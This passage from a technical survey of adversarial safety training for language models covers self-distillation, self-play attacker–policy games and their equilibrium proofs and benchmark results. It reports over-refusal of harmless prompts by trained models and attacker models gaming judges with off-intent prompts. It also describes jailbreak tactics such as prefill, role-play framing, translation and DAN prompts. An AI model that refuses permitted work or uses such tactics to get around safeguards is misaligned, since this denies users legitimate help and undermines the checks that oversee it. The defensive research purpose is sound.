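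Both losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose the refusal's log-probability falls from −2 to −10 and the harmful answer's falls from −1 to −14. The difference has improved by 5, but the refusal's probability has dropped from 13.5% to less than 0.01%. Nearly all the probability is now on responses that were not included in either loss.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. In small experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop came mainly from training pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations, and removing those pairs prevented it. The risk is probably smaller in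 adversarial training, because a refusal and a phishing email are much less alike than "No" and "Never", but it could increase if the harmful response opens with warnings and apologies.

Irpan and colleagues tried preference training with DPO, using the answer to the plain prompt as y⁺ and the answer to the edited prompt as y⁻. DPO often stopped at least as many jailbreaks as their supervised method, but it made the models less willing to answer harmless prompts.

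### Reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses

Reinforcement learning needs no prepared response. The policy answers the edited prompt, a judge scores the answer, and training maximises:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

R is the reward, and the KL term discourages large departures from the original policy. On this prompt the original policy wrote the phishing email, so the KL term favours repeating that failure, and the reward has to outweigh it. A reward for harmlessness alone would favour refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) therefore includes a reward term that discourages refusals of harmless prompts.

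The score applies to the whole response, so it doesn't show at which token the answer went wrong. Training also rarely produces bad openings once the policy learns to avoid them. If the policy opens with "Sure" once in 1,000 responses, a batch of 16 contains no such opening 98.4% of the time, so the policy gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

A developer can force the policy to practice recovering from flawed reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) starts some of the policy's reasoning with an unsafe passage written by another model. The policy earns a high reward only if it overrides that passage and answers safely. For harmless prompts, the inserted passage is too cautious, and the policy has to overcome that caution instead.

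### The recovery probability

Akhondzadeh and colleagues separate two abilities: starting a refusal, and returning to one after a compliant opening. Their recovery probability measures the second. For a prefix w:

$$r_\theta(x',w)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x',w)}\big[\text{the completed response refuses } x\big]$$

If w is empty, this is the ordinary refusal rate. The value at any prefix is an average over the possible next tokens v:

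$$r_\theta(x',w)=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x',w)\;r_\theta(x',wv)$$

Suppose a policy opens with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time and always refuses afterwards. The other 0.1% of the time, it opens with "Sure" and goes on to refuse in only 5% of cases. Its overall refusal rate is 99.905%, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal how rarely it refuses after "Sure".

By Proposition 1, if training never evaluates a compliant prefix or any of its continuations, two policies can have exactly the same training loss even though one always recovers from that prefix and the other never does. Their ordinary refusal rates differ by at most the probability of reaching the prefix.

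Proposition 2 covers the away loss, which evaluates prefixes of a harmful answer but penalises only the next token of that answer. If a policy gives that token zero probability, the loss is the same whether the policy begins a refusal or continues the harmful answer in different words.

Both propositions assume that a policy's distributions at different prefixes can vary independently. In a real network, all prefixes share the same parameters, so learning to refuse at one may help at another. The propositions therefore show only that these losses don't determine recovery, and experiments are needed to measure how well a trained network recovers. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that recovery may be weak, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

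Qi and colleagues trained models directly to recover after starting a harmful answer. Their data paired 256 harmful requests with a harmful answer cut off after up to 100 tokens, followed by a refusal. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of a 40-token prefill attack fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of token search on the same set of requests fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. *AdvChain* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning by training models on flawed steps followed by corrections. Both methods take the harmful openings or flawed steps from a prepared dataset, and these may differ from the ones the policy produces under attack.

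### Adversarial self-distillation

Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) trains the policy on bad response openings that it generated itself. It uses two copies of the policy, a student that sees the edited prompt and a teacher that sees the original request. The teacher stays fixed during each round.

1. Five kinds of attack produce edited prompts against the current policy. ASD keeps up to 16 successful prompts for each combination of request and attack.
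2. The student answers a sample of these prompts, and a judge selects the harmful answers.
3. The teacher reads each selected answer and calculates, at every position, the probabilities it would give to the next token.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The updated student then becomes both student and teacher for the next round.

The attacks include token search, repeated rewriting and diffusion prompts, but no generator trained for the purpose. A developer could use one in the first step without changing the rest. The loss at position t is:

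$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|q_t)=\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},\qquad p_t(v)=\pi_\theta(v\mid x',y_{<t}),\quad q_t(v)=\pi_{\theta_0}(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here y is the student's answer, and θ₀ are the teacher's parameters. To save memory, ASD compares only the teacher's 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

Suppose the student has written the first line of the phishing email. It assigns a probability of 90% to continuing and 10% to a word that begins a refusal, while the teacher assigns 30% and 70%. The loss is 0.9 log 3 + 0.1 log(1/7), or about 0.79, and it falls as the student shifts probability towards refusing. The student therefore learns to refuse partway through its own harmful answer, even though nobody has written an example of this.

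A third proposition links this loss to recovery. If K(w) is the expected sum of the token losses over the rest of the response, then:

$$\big|r_\theta(x',w)-r_{\theta_0}(x,w)\big|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

If K(w) is 0.02, the student's recovery probability is within 10 percentage points of the teacher's. But K(w) is a sum over tokens, so it grows with length. An average loss of only 0.001 per token over 200 tokens gives K(w) = 0.2 and a gap of up to 32 points. A small gap also doesn't help if the teacher itself fails to recover. For Llama-3-8B, Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave the teacher an extra instruction saying that the request was harmful and that the teacher must refuse it.

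In a close forerunner, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to train on the student's own answers. They used the same teacher and student arrangement, with a fixed set of edited prompts, and compared it with supervised training on the teacher's answers. They then trained a separate attacker by reinforcement learning against each finished model. The attacker succeeded on about 12% of new requests against the supervised Qwen3-4B and 4% against the supervised Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% for the versions trained on their own answers. The paper gives conflicting averages for the supervised method, so the figures for single models are a better guide. On gpt-oss-20b the two methods were about equally robust, but supervised training reduced the model to single-digit scores on three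 tests of general ability.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar result without adversarial prompts. Averaged over five model configurations, training a model on answers it had generated in advance was better for safety and reasoning than training it on another model's answers, and scoring its own answers as it learned was better still. Most of the useful signal may come from a few tokens. In *EOPSA* (2026), about 8% of tokens account for 80% of it.

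### Comparison with DAT

The table gives Akhondzadeh and colleagues' results on 100 new harmful requests. The column for repeated requests covers 1,000 answers to each unedited request. DAT + ASD is the released DAT model after two rounds of ASD.

| Model and training | Token search | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | Repeated requests | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
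| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 91% | 92% | 99% | 29% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| DAT | 6% | 35% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| ASD | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
| DAT + ASD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 59% | 70% | 100% | 37% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

ASD's advantage over DAT shrinks if we exclude repeated rewriting, the attack behind most of DAT's failures. Based on the table, at least one of the other attacks would succeed on Qwen for 11% to 12% of requests after ASD and 11% to 19% after DAT. On Llama, the figures would be 8% after ASD and 15% to 17% after DAT. ASD also trained the models on rewriting attacks, while DAT trained them on diffusion prompts and perturbed embeddings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new loss from that of training on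 a broader set of attacks.

The Llama result is also somewhat favourable because Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran ten rounds and reported the seventh, which had the lowest any-attack rate on the test requests. The rate was 14% after the ninth round and 16% after the tenth. By then the attacks caused almost no failures on the training requests, so the model had little to learn from.

In the recovery test, Akhondzadeh and colleagues took openings from harmful answers by the original models, placed them after the plain request, and let each trained model continue. On Qwen, DAT's explicit refusals had disappeared by an opening length of eight tokens. The model mostly stopped or repeated itself, and occasionally complied. ASD refused more often than DAT at every length tested, but its lead narrowed as the opening grew.

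On Llama, the DAT and ASD models both complied 9% of the time after eight tokens, and DAT explicitly refused more often (16% vs. 6% for ASD). Better recovery therefore can't fully explain ASD's lower attack rates on Llama. The test also used plain requests, while ASD trains recovery under edited ones.

### Preserving ordinary behaviour

A policy can satisfy any of the losses on harmful prompts by refusing every request. R2D2 came close to doing this even though its training included ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in R2D2's training data were mostly commands, so it had learned to refuse commands.

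Developers add a term that covers harmless prompts b. One option is ordinary supervised training on good answers to them. Another is a KL penalty, which Hu and colleagues used because it gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness:

$$L_{\text{keep}}=\mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid b)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid b)\big)\big]$$

If the original policy had several good ways to answer, supervised training on one of them makes the others less likely. The KL penalty discourages this because it is lowest when all the probabilities stay the same. The preference loss of Xhonneux and colleagues contains an implicit KL penalty, so they used it without harmless prompts.

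ASD reverses the order of the two distributions in Hu and colleagues' divergence and calculates it on the student's own answers to harmless prompts. Suppose the original policy refuses a harmless prompt 0.01% of the time and the trained policy refuses it 30% of the time. Counting only the choice between refusing and answering, the divergence is 0.36 in Hu and colleagues' direction and 2.15 in ASD's, so ASD penalises over-refusal about six times as heavily in this example.

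Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed the harmless prompts to test their effect. They used Llama-3-8B with the settings from their Qwen experiments. They trained the supervised version on the teacher's answers to the original requests.

| Training | Rounds | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD with harmless prompts | 1 | 98% | 75.6% |
| ASD without harmless prompts | 1 | 1% | 0.0% |
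| Supervised with harmless prompts | 1 | 51% | 40.4% |
| Supervised with harmless prompts | 3 | 2% | 3.6% |
| Supervised without harmless prompts | 1 | 4% | 1.2% |

After one round of ASD without harmless prompts, the model resisted nearly every attack but also refused every safe prompt. After three rounds of supervised training, the model was almost as unhelpful, even though the training included harmless prompts. The final ASD model struck a much better balance, as attacks succeeded 8% of the time and it answered 44.0% of safe prompts. But its training also used smaller updates and a teacher told to refuse, and half of its harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so the improvement may not be due to the loss alone.

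ASD for Qwen used only ordinary conversations as harmless prompts, and over-refusal was worse. The model refused 68% of safe prompts that use a word such as "kill" in a harmless sense, compared with 20% for DAT and 8% for the original model. It called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so. Its MMLU score fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%, so it did not reflect the over-refusal.

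Self-distillation may not have to cause this much over-refusal. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the teacher a written safety policy and reports less over-refusal on XSTest than other training methods. ASD's training of Qwen could also include harmless prompts that look harmful, as its training of Llama did.

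## Training the generator and the policy against each other

A fixed generator becomes less useful as the policy learns. Suppose it turns 95% of harmful requests into film scripts and translates the other 5%, and the policy at first fails on 60% of each. After some training, the policy fails on 1% of the film scripts but still fails on 60% of the translations. Translations now cause about three-quarters of the failures but make up only one or two prompts in a batch of 32. A generator that kept learning would switch to translation.

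Joint training updates both models, so the generator can follow the policy's remaining weaknesses. Researchers then usually call the generator the attacker.

### One round of joint training

A typical round works as follows.

1. The developer draws a batch of seed prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites each seed, trying to keep its intent.
3. The policy answers the rewritten prompts.
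4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each prompt kept its intent and whether each answer was harmful or a refusal.
5. One update makes the policy's better answers more likely, and another makes the attacker's more successful prompts more likely.

The next round starts from the updated models. Some methods update both models in every round, and others freeze one model for several steps while the other learns. In the example above, translations earn the attacker a reward 60% of the time and film scripts 1% of the time, so the attacker shifts towards translation. The policy then sees many more translations and learns to refuse them.

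### Cycles and mixed equilibria

Training the policy against translations may weaken its defence against film scripts. In the extreme case, the policy can guard against only one weakness at a time, and the attacker must choose which one to attack. The table gives invented attack success rates.

| Policy guards against | Attack by film script | Attack by translation |
|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 0% | 40% |
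| Translation | 60% | 0% |

If the policy guards against film scripts, the attacker's best choice is translation. The policy's best response is then to guard against translation, so the attacker returns to film scripts and the policy returns to guarding against them. This cycle can repeat forever.

The cycle stops if both choose at random in the right proportions. If the policy guards against film scripts with probability p, film scripts succeed with probability 0.6(1 − p) and translations with probability 0.4p. The two are equal at p = 0.6, where either attack succeeds 24% of the time. If the attacker uses film scripts 40% of the time, the policy can't push the success rate below 24%. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing alone. The equilibrium is called mixed because both sides randomise.

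A real policy conditions its response on the prompt, so it could in principle refuse both kinds of attack. The cycle arises only if training against one kind weakens its defence against the other.

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained separate attacker and policy models by reinforcement learning. They measure the distance from equilibrium by how much the two sides could gain by switching strategy:

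$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mu)-\min_{\mu'}J(\pi,\mu')$$

J is the policy's average reward against the attacker μ. For the table, we define the reward as minus the attack success rate. When the policy guards against film scripts and the attacker uses translation, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. The policy could reduce this to zero, so the gap is 0.4.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √T, where T is the number of rounds. But this holds for the average of the models from all rounds, which means picking one of the saved policies at random for each response. The proof also assumes that every update finds the exact optimum. Their practical method instead returns the last pair of models, which may still be cycling.

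MART, another method from 2024, also trained an attacker and a policy over several rounds. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods whose attackers were still partly fixed or trained offline. Later methods generate new attacks against the current policy throughout training.

### Self-RedTeam's game and rewards

Self-RedTeam, released in 2025 and presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses one model as both attacker and policy. An instruction sets the model's role. In each role, the model reasons before answering, and only the answer reaches the opponent.

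The training set has 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the policy unchanged. The attacker tries to make the harmless seeds it rewrites look suspicious while keeping them harmless, so the policy can't win by refusing everything.

WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The table shows the policy's rewards, assuming each reward has a magnitude of 1.

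| Prompt | Response | Safety reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of this total, which makes the core of the game zero-sum. It also gets +1 if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed, and −1 otherwise. Both roles get a reward for following the required format.

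The reward for preserving intent compares only the classes, so the attacker can replace a request for a phishing email with a request for disinformation without losing the reward. The other rewards can also outweigh it. With the values in the table, the attacker gets −1 for a faithful harmless prompt that the policy answers well, but +1 if it turns the same seed into a harmful prompt and the policy complies.

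The update uses a policy gradient with a KL penalty. For token t of a response, the advantage is:

$$A_t = R-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_0(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

R is the total reward for that role, and π₀ is the model before training. Self-RedTeam subtracts the average advantage and divides by the standard deviation separately for each role, so attacks are compared only with other attacks. Suppose the attacker's rewards average −1 and the policy's average +1. If training pooled them, an attack with a reward slightly above −1 would still fall below the pooled average, and training would discourage it.

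Training on these rewards alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. The full method therefore adds supervised training on 30,000 of the original model's answers to ordinary prompts.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, the paper that introduced Self-RedTeam, proves a theorem about a simplified game. An unsafe response gets a reward of −1, and a safe one gets between 0 and 1. If the attacker and the policy π* are at a Nash equilibrium, then for every prompt x:

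$$r\big(x,\pi^*(x)\big)\ge 0$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium policy gives an unsafe response to some prompt x₀. An attacker that always sent x₀ would reduce the policy's reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the policy's reward at equilibrium must be −1. But the policy could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so it would gain by switching, which can't happen at equilibrium.

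This proof assumes that the policy gives one fixed response to each prompt. If the policy samples its responses, the proof shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt whose best response is a refusal worth 0, and the policy refuses. On another prompt, the policy gives a harmful answer half the time and an excellent safe answer, worth 1, the other half. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, so this is still an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as safety only in expectation.

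Their own theorem uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the policy gives a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusal is always available and worth at least 0, so every response the policy might give is safe. This conclusion is stronger, but the theorem assumes the policy already responds optimally to every prompt, which is most of what a developer wants to achieve.

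Real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium. If the gap defined above is ε, the same argument shows that the average reward is at least −ε on every prompt. When every safe response has a reward of exactly 0, a gap of 0.05 means that at most 5% of responses to any prompt are harmful. But a developer can't measure the gap without finding the prompt on which the policy does worst, which is the problem joint training was meant to solve.

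"Safe" in the theorem also means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, the policy may give that answer at equilibrium. As a check, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different reward model, Qwen3Guard. It did better on 8 of 11 measures than the version trained with WildGuard, even though WildGuard scored the tests that needed a classifier. The policy had evidently learned more than the quirks of one reward model, although two reward models can share mistakes.

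The remaining assumption is that the reward for a plain refusal is zero, or at least never negative. In Self-RedTeam, the reward for refusing a harmless prompt is r_harm − r_refusal, the safety reward minus the refusal reward. The reward for a harmful response to a prompt that the judge considers harmless is r_refusal − r_harm. The proof therefore works for these rewards only if r_harm is larger than r_refusal. If both are 1, that harmful response gets a reward of 0 and would be safe under the theorem.

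### Self-RedTeam's results

The paper reports that training reduced attack success by up to 95%. The largest reduction was on plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On adversarial prompts from the same test, it fell from 23.7% to 9.4%, a reduction of 60%. A multi-turn attack still succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 80% of the time, compared with 88% before training.

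The table shows the ablations on Qwen2.5-14B. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak are sets of adversarial prompts. The last column shows the length-adjusted rate at which another language model preferred the policy's answers to a reference model's.

| Training | WildGuardTest attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
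| Fixed prompts | 9.4% | 51.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed prompts and supervised training | 12.2% | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and supervised training | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play clearly beat training on fixed prompts here. The supervised examples restored conversation quality but reduced robustness somewhat. On Llama-3.1-8B, with supervised training in both cases, self-play had a smaller advantage. It lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 25.9% to 21.4% but raised it slightly on HarmBench's adversarial prompts, from 13.7% to 14.4%.

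The private reasoning mattered mainly for Llama. Removing it from self-play cut the policy's answer rate on harmless prompts that resembled attacks from 85.2% to 52.8%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate barely changed.

Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed policy, as measured by the similarity of sentence embeddings. GPT-4o sorted samples of the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker with the fixed target used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed context, in 86.3% of its attacks, while the most common tactic in self-play accounted for 29.8%. However, the self-play attacks were only about 4% more diverse than those from an untrained attacker, so the main effect of self-play was to prevent the loss of variety that training against a fixed target causes.

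### Shared or separate models

*Chasing Moving Targets* gives two reasons for sharing weights. A second model would roughly double the memory needed. A model that attacks itself may also find its own weaknesses, whereas a policy trained against an outside attacker may overfit to that attacker's typical attacks.

AdvGame, from December 2025, uses separate models for the attacker and the policy. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when instructed is necessarily unsafe as a policy. They also expect shared weights to mix the two objectives and reduce the variety of attacks, or to produce an attacker that refuses to attack. Wen and colleagues add that opposite goals produce conflicting gradients.

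Self-RedTeam's results support part of this. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker refused to write 25.3% of its attacks, apparently because the policy's safety training carried over into the attacking role. With the Qwen models, the refusal rate was at most 0.11%. Self-RedTeam also recommends adding safeguards before deploying the trained model, since its attack instructions could make it act as the attacker.

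### AdvGame's objection to a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the policy does badly. Paulus and colleagues point out that this makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker could win by confusing the policy into producing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to decline a harmful request. This would teach the policy little about safety.

AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the policy treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. The attacker succeeds if the policy gives a compliant answer when the seed is harmful or avoids answering when it is harmless, and gibberish prompts achieve neither.

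The policy gives two responses to each of the attacker's two versions of a seed. The judge picks the better response to each version, then uses those two responses to compare the versions. An attack therefore gets little credit for one bad answer if the policy's other answer was good. The attacker and the policy both train on these preferences with DPO.

Because of the KL penalties, each model has a single best response to its opponent. For the policy, it is:

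$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy's best response under the KL penalty depends on the prompt but not on how often the attacker sends it, so the cycle in the two-by-two game can't occur if the policy can choose its response to each prompt independently. When the penalty's weight β is 0.1, as in AdvGame, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 22,000. A policy that originally complied with a harmful prompt 90% of the time would then comply about 0.04% of the time. The equilibrium therefore leaves a small chance of harm, which the Self-RedTeam theorem doesn't account for because it ignores the KL penalty.

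On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks that repeatedly rewrote requests with PAIR succeeded for 7.2% of requests after AdvGame, compared with 45.0% before training and 37.2% after Self-RedTeam. Token search succeeded for 25.3% after AdvGame and 23.4% after Self-RedTeam. AdvGame may have done no better against token search because it trains only on natural language. On Llama-3.1-8B, the policy answered 98.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts before AdvGame and 69.9% after it.

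These results don't isolate the effect of separate weights. AdvGame also had a larger judge and ran for up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, while Self-RedTeam ran for two to four hours on four H200s. AdvGame's ablations on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that other choices mattered more than training the attacker.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success |
|---|---|---|
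| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No moving average of the models | 19.9% | 49.5% |

### Preparing the attacker

If the attacker starts out weak, the policy may win almost every game and leave it with nothing to learn from. MAGIC and AdvGRPO both train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where this problem is easy to see. The model generates a group of attempts for the same prompt, and the update compares each reward with the group's average:

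$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose an attack gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If 1% of attacks succeed, 92% of groups of eight attacks contain no success. Every attack in such a group gets the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

Wen and colleagues first use supervised learning to train MAGIC's attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, including the reasoning behind each rewrite. They then alternate between training the attacker and training the policy. Later attacks combined strategies that the attacker had learned separately. For example, one attack set up a role-play and translated the whole request into French.

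On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced attack success on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%. It was less effective against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3%. Freezing the prepared attacker reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 12.7%, compared with 19.8% for joint training. But the policy trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 94.5% for joint training. Joint training in MAGIC therefore reduced over-refusal but left the policy less robust on WildJailbreak, while in AdvGame it improved robustness.

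*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) introduced AdvGRPO. The attacker first trains against a fixed model. Training then alternates between the attacker and the policy, switching every 10 steps. AdvGRPO scores several qualities of each output and normalises each score separately before combining them, so that a score with little variation still affects the update.

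Without the attacker's head start, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. The standard deviation across three runs was 16.9 points without the head start and 5.4 with it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in their setup, but all of AdvGRPO's ablation runs kept the policy helpful on harmless prompts.

### An attack reward without a judge

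Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, measure an attack's success from the policy's own probabilities. Their data give a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ for each prompt. A rewritten prompt x′ gets this reward:

$$R(x')=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_0(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x')}$$

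The first term is large when the policy favours the rejected response. The second term reduces the reward if the original model also favoured that response. Suppose the first logarithm is 3 for two prompts, while the second is 2 for the first prompt and 10 for the other. With α at 0.2, the rewards are 2.6 and 1.0, so the attacker gets a higher reward for the first prompt, which exposes a weakness more specific to the current policy.

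The attacker writes eight versions of each prompt and trains on the best and worst with DPO. The policy trains on the best version, paired with the original responses. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of direct harmful requests fell from 56.3% to 11.3%, compared with 31.3% when the attacker stayed fixed. False refusals on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 40.9%.

This method avoids a judge's errors, but the reward doesn't measure whether the original responses still suit the rewritten prompt. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the rejected answer may become the right one, as with the counterfactual edits discussed earlier. Training the policy to reject that answer would make it refuse even more harmless requests.

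### Comparing the methods on one model

Four of the methods have results for the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the rate before and after training. DAN is a set of prompts that ask a model to play a character without restrictions.

| Method | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
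| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| AdvGRPO, attacker of 7 billion parameters | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, attacker of 14 billion parameters | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

The starting rates differ because the studies used different judges and test settings, so it is safer to compare each method with its own starting point. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's 81.2% on XSTest into a table where the untrained model scored 95.6%, which makes AdvGame appear to cause much more over-refusal than it did.

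### Attackers that repeat one strategy

Zheng and colleagues show that, without a reward for diversity, the attacker in their game converges to a single prompt. With an entropy bonus of weight γ, it spreads its choices according to:

$$\mu(x)\propto e^{-r(x)/\gamma}$$

Here r(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x. If two prompts have rewards of 0.10 and 0.15 and γ is 0.1, the attacker uses the lower-reward prompt 62% of the time instead of always. The practical method rewards the attacker for prompts that differ from all earlier ones in both wording and meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings.

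Varying individual words at random isn't enough to make an attacker vary its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker almost always presented a harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. When they added a bonus for less predictable tokens, the settings became more varied, including documentaries and training courses, but the attacker still relied on a fictional or professional excuse. Attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A larger bonus made the text incoherent, and a second method, which kept token randomness stable, didn't change the strategy either.

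That experiment used a fixed target, so its result is consistent with Self-RedTeam's finding about attackers trained alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrow attacks also explain why AdvGRPO's policies remained weak on DAN. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or giving the attacker different instructions during training.

### Policies that refuse everything and prompts that cheat

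In MAGIC's ablation without an attacker, the policy trained on plain harmful prompts and answered only 49.6% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks. The full method raised this to 96.8%. Harmless seed prompts help because the attacker learns to make them look suspicious, so the policy has to learn to distinguish them from real attacks.

Attackers can also gain rewards with invalid prompts. When Self-RedTeam's attacker trained against a fixed policy, the share of its prompts that stayed in the seed's class fell to about 60%. AdvGame's check on intent guards against this, and AdvGRPO multiplies the score for faithfulness by the others:

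$$P=\frac{f\,(c+h)}{200}$$

The scores for faithfulness f, use of the assigned strategy c, and coherence h each run from 0 to 10. A prompt with f = 2 and c = h = 10 gets 0.2, while one with f = 10 and c = h = 6 gets 0.6.

AdvGRPO also uses simple rules to catch outputs that exploit the judge. The attacker's prompt score becomes zero if its message contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which usually mean that the attacker has answered the harmful request itself. The policy gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because switching languages could fool the judge.

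### Forgetting earlier attacks

Once the attacker switches from film scripts to translations, the policy no longer trains against film scripts and may lose its defence against them. That would restart the cycle in the two-by-two game. To reduce this risk, developers can keep old attacks in the training data or make the models change more slowly.

AdvGame does the latter, generating prompts and responses with versions of the two models whose parameters are moving averages over recent steps. Removing the averages raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%, the largest effect in its ablations. Paulus and colleagues think that training without them overfits to recent changes, although the experiment doesn't show whether the policy had forgotten particular attacks.

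A developer can detect forgetting by saving the attackers from earlier rounds and testing the latest policy against all of them. Wen and colleagues ran such a test with 320 harmful requests, pairing attackers and policies from different stages of MAGIC's training. The attacker improved early on, but the policy adapted quickly, and the attacker then made less and less progress. Bullwinkel and colleagues also propose training the attacker against a varied pool of policies, which would keep it from specialising in the latest policy's weaknesses.

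## GPT-Red: self-play training at production scale

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO train fairly small open models, mostly on single chat prompts. OpenAI has trained attackers against its own products, including agents, which are language models that take actions for a user. Agents read web pages, emails and files, which exposes them to prompt injection.

### The attacker for the Atlas browser

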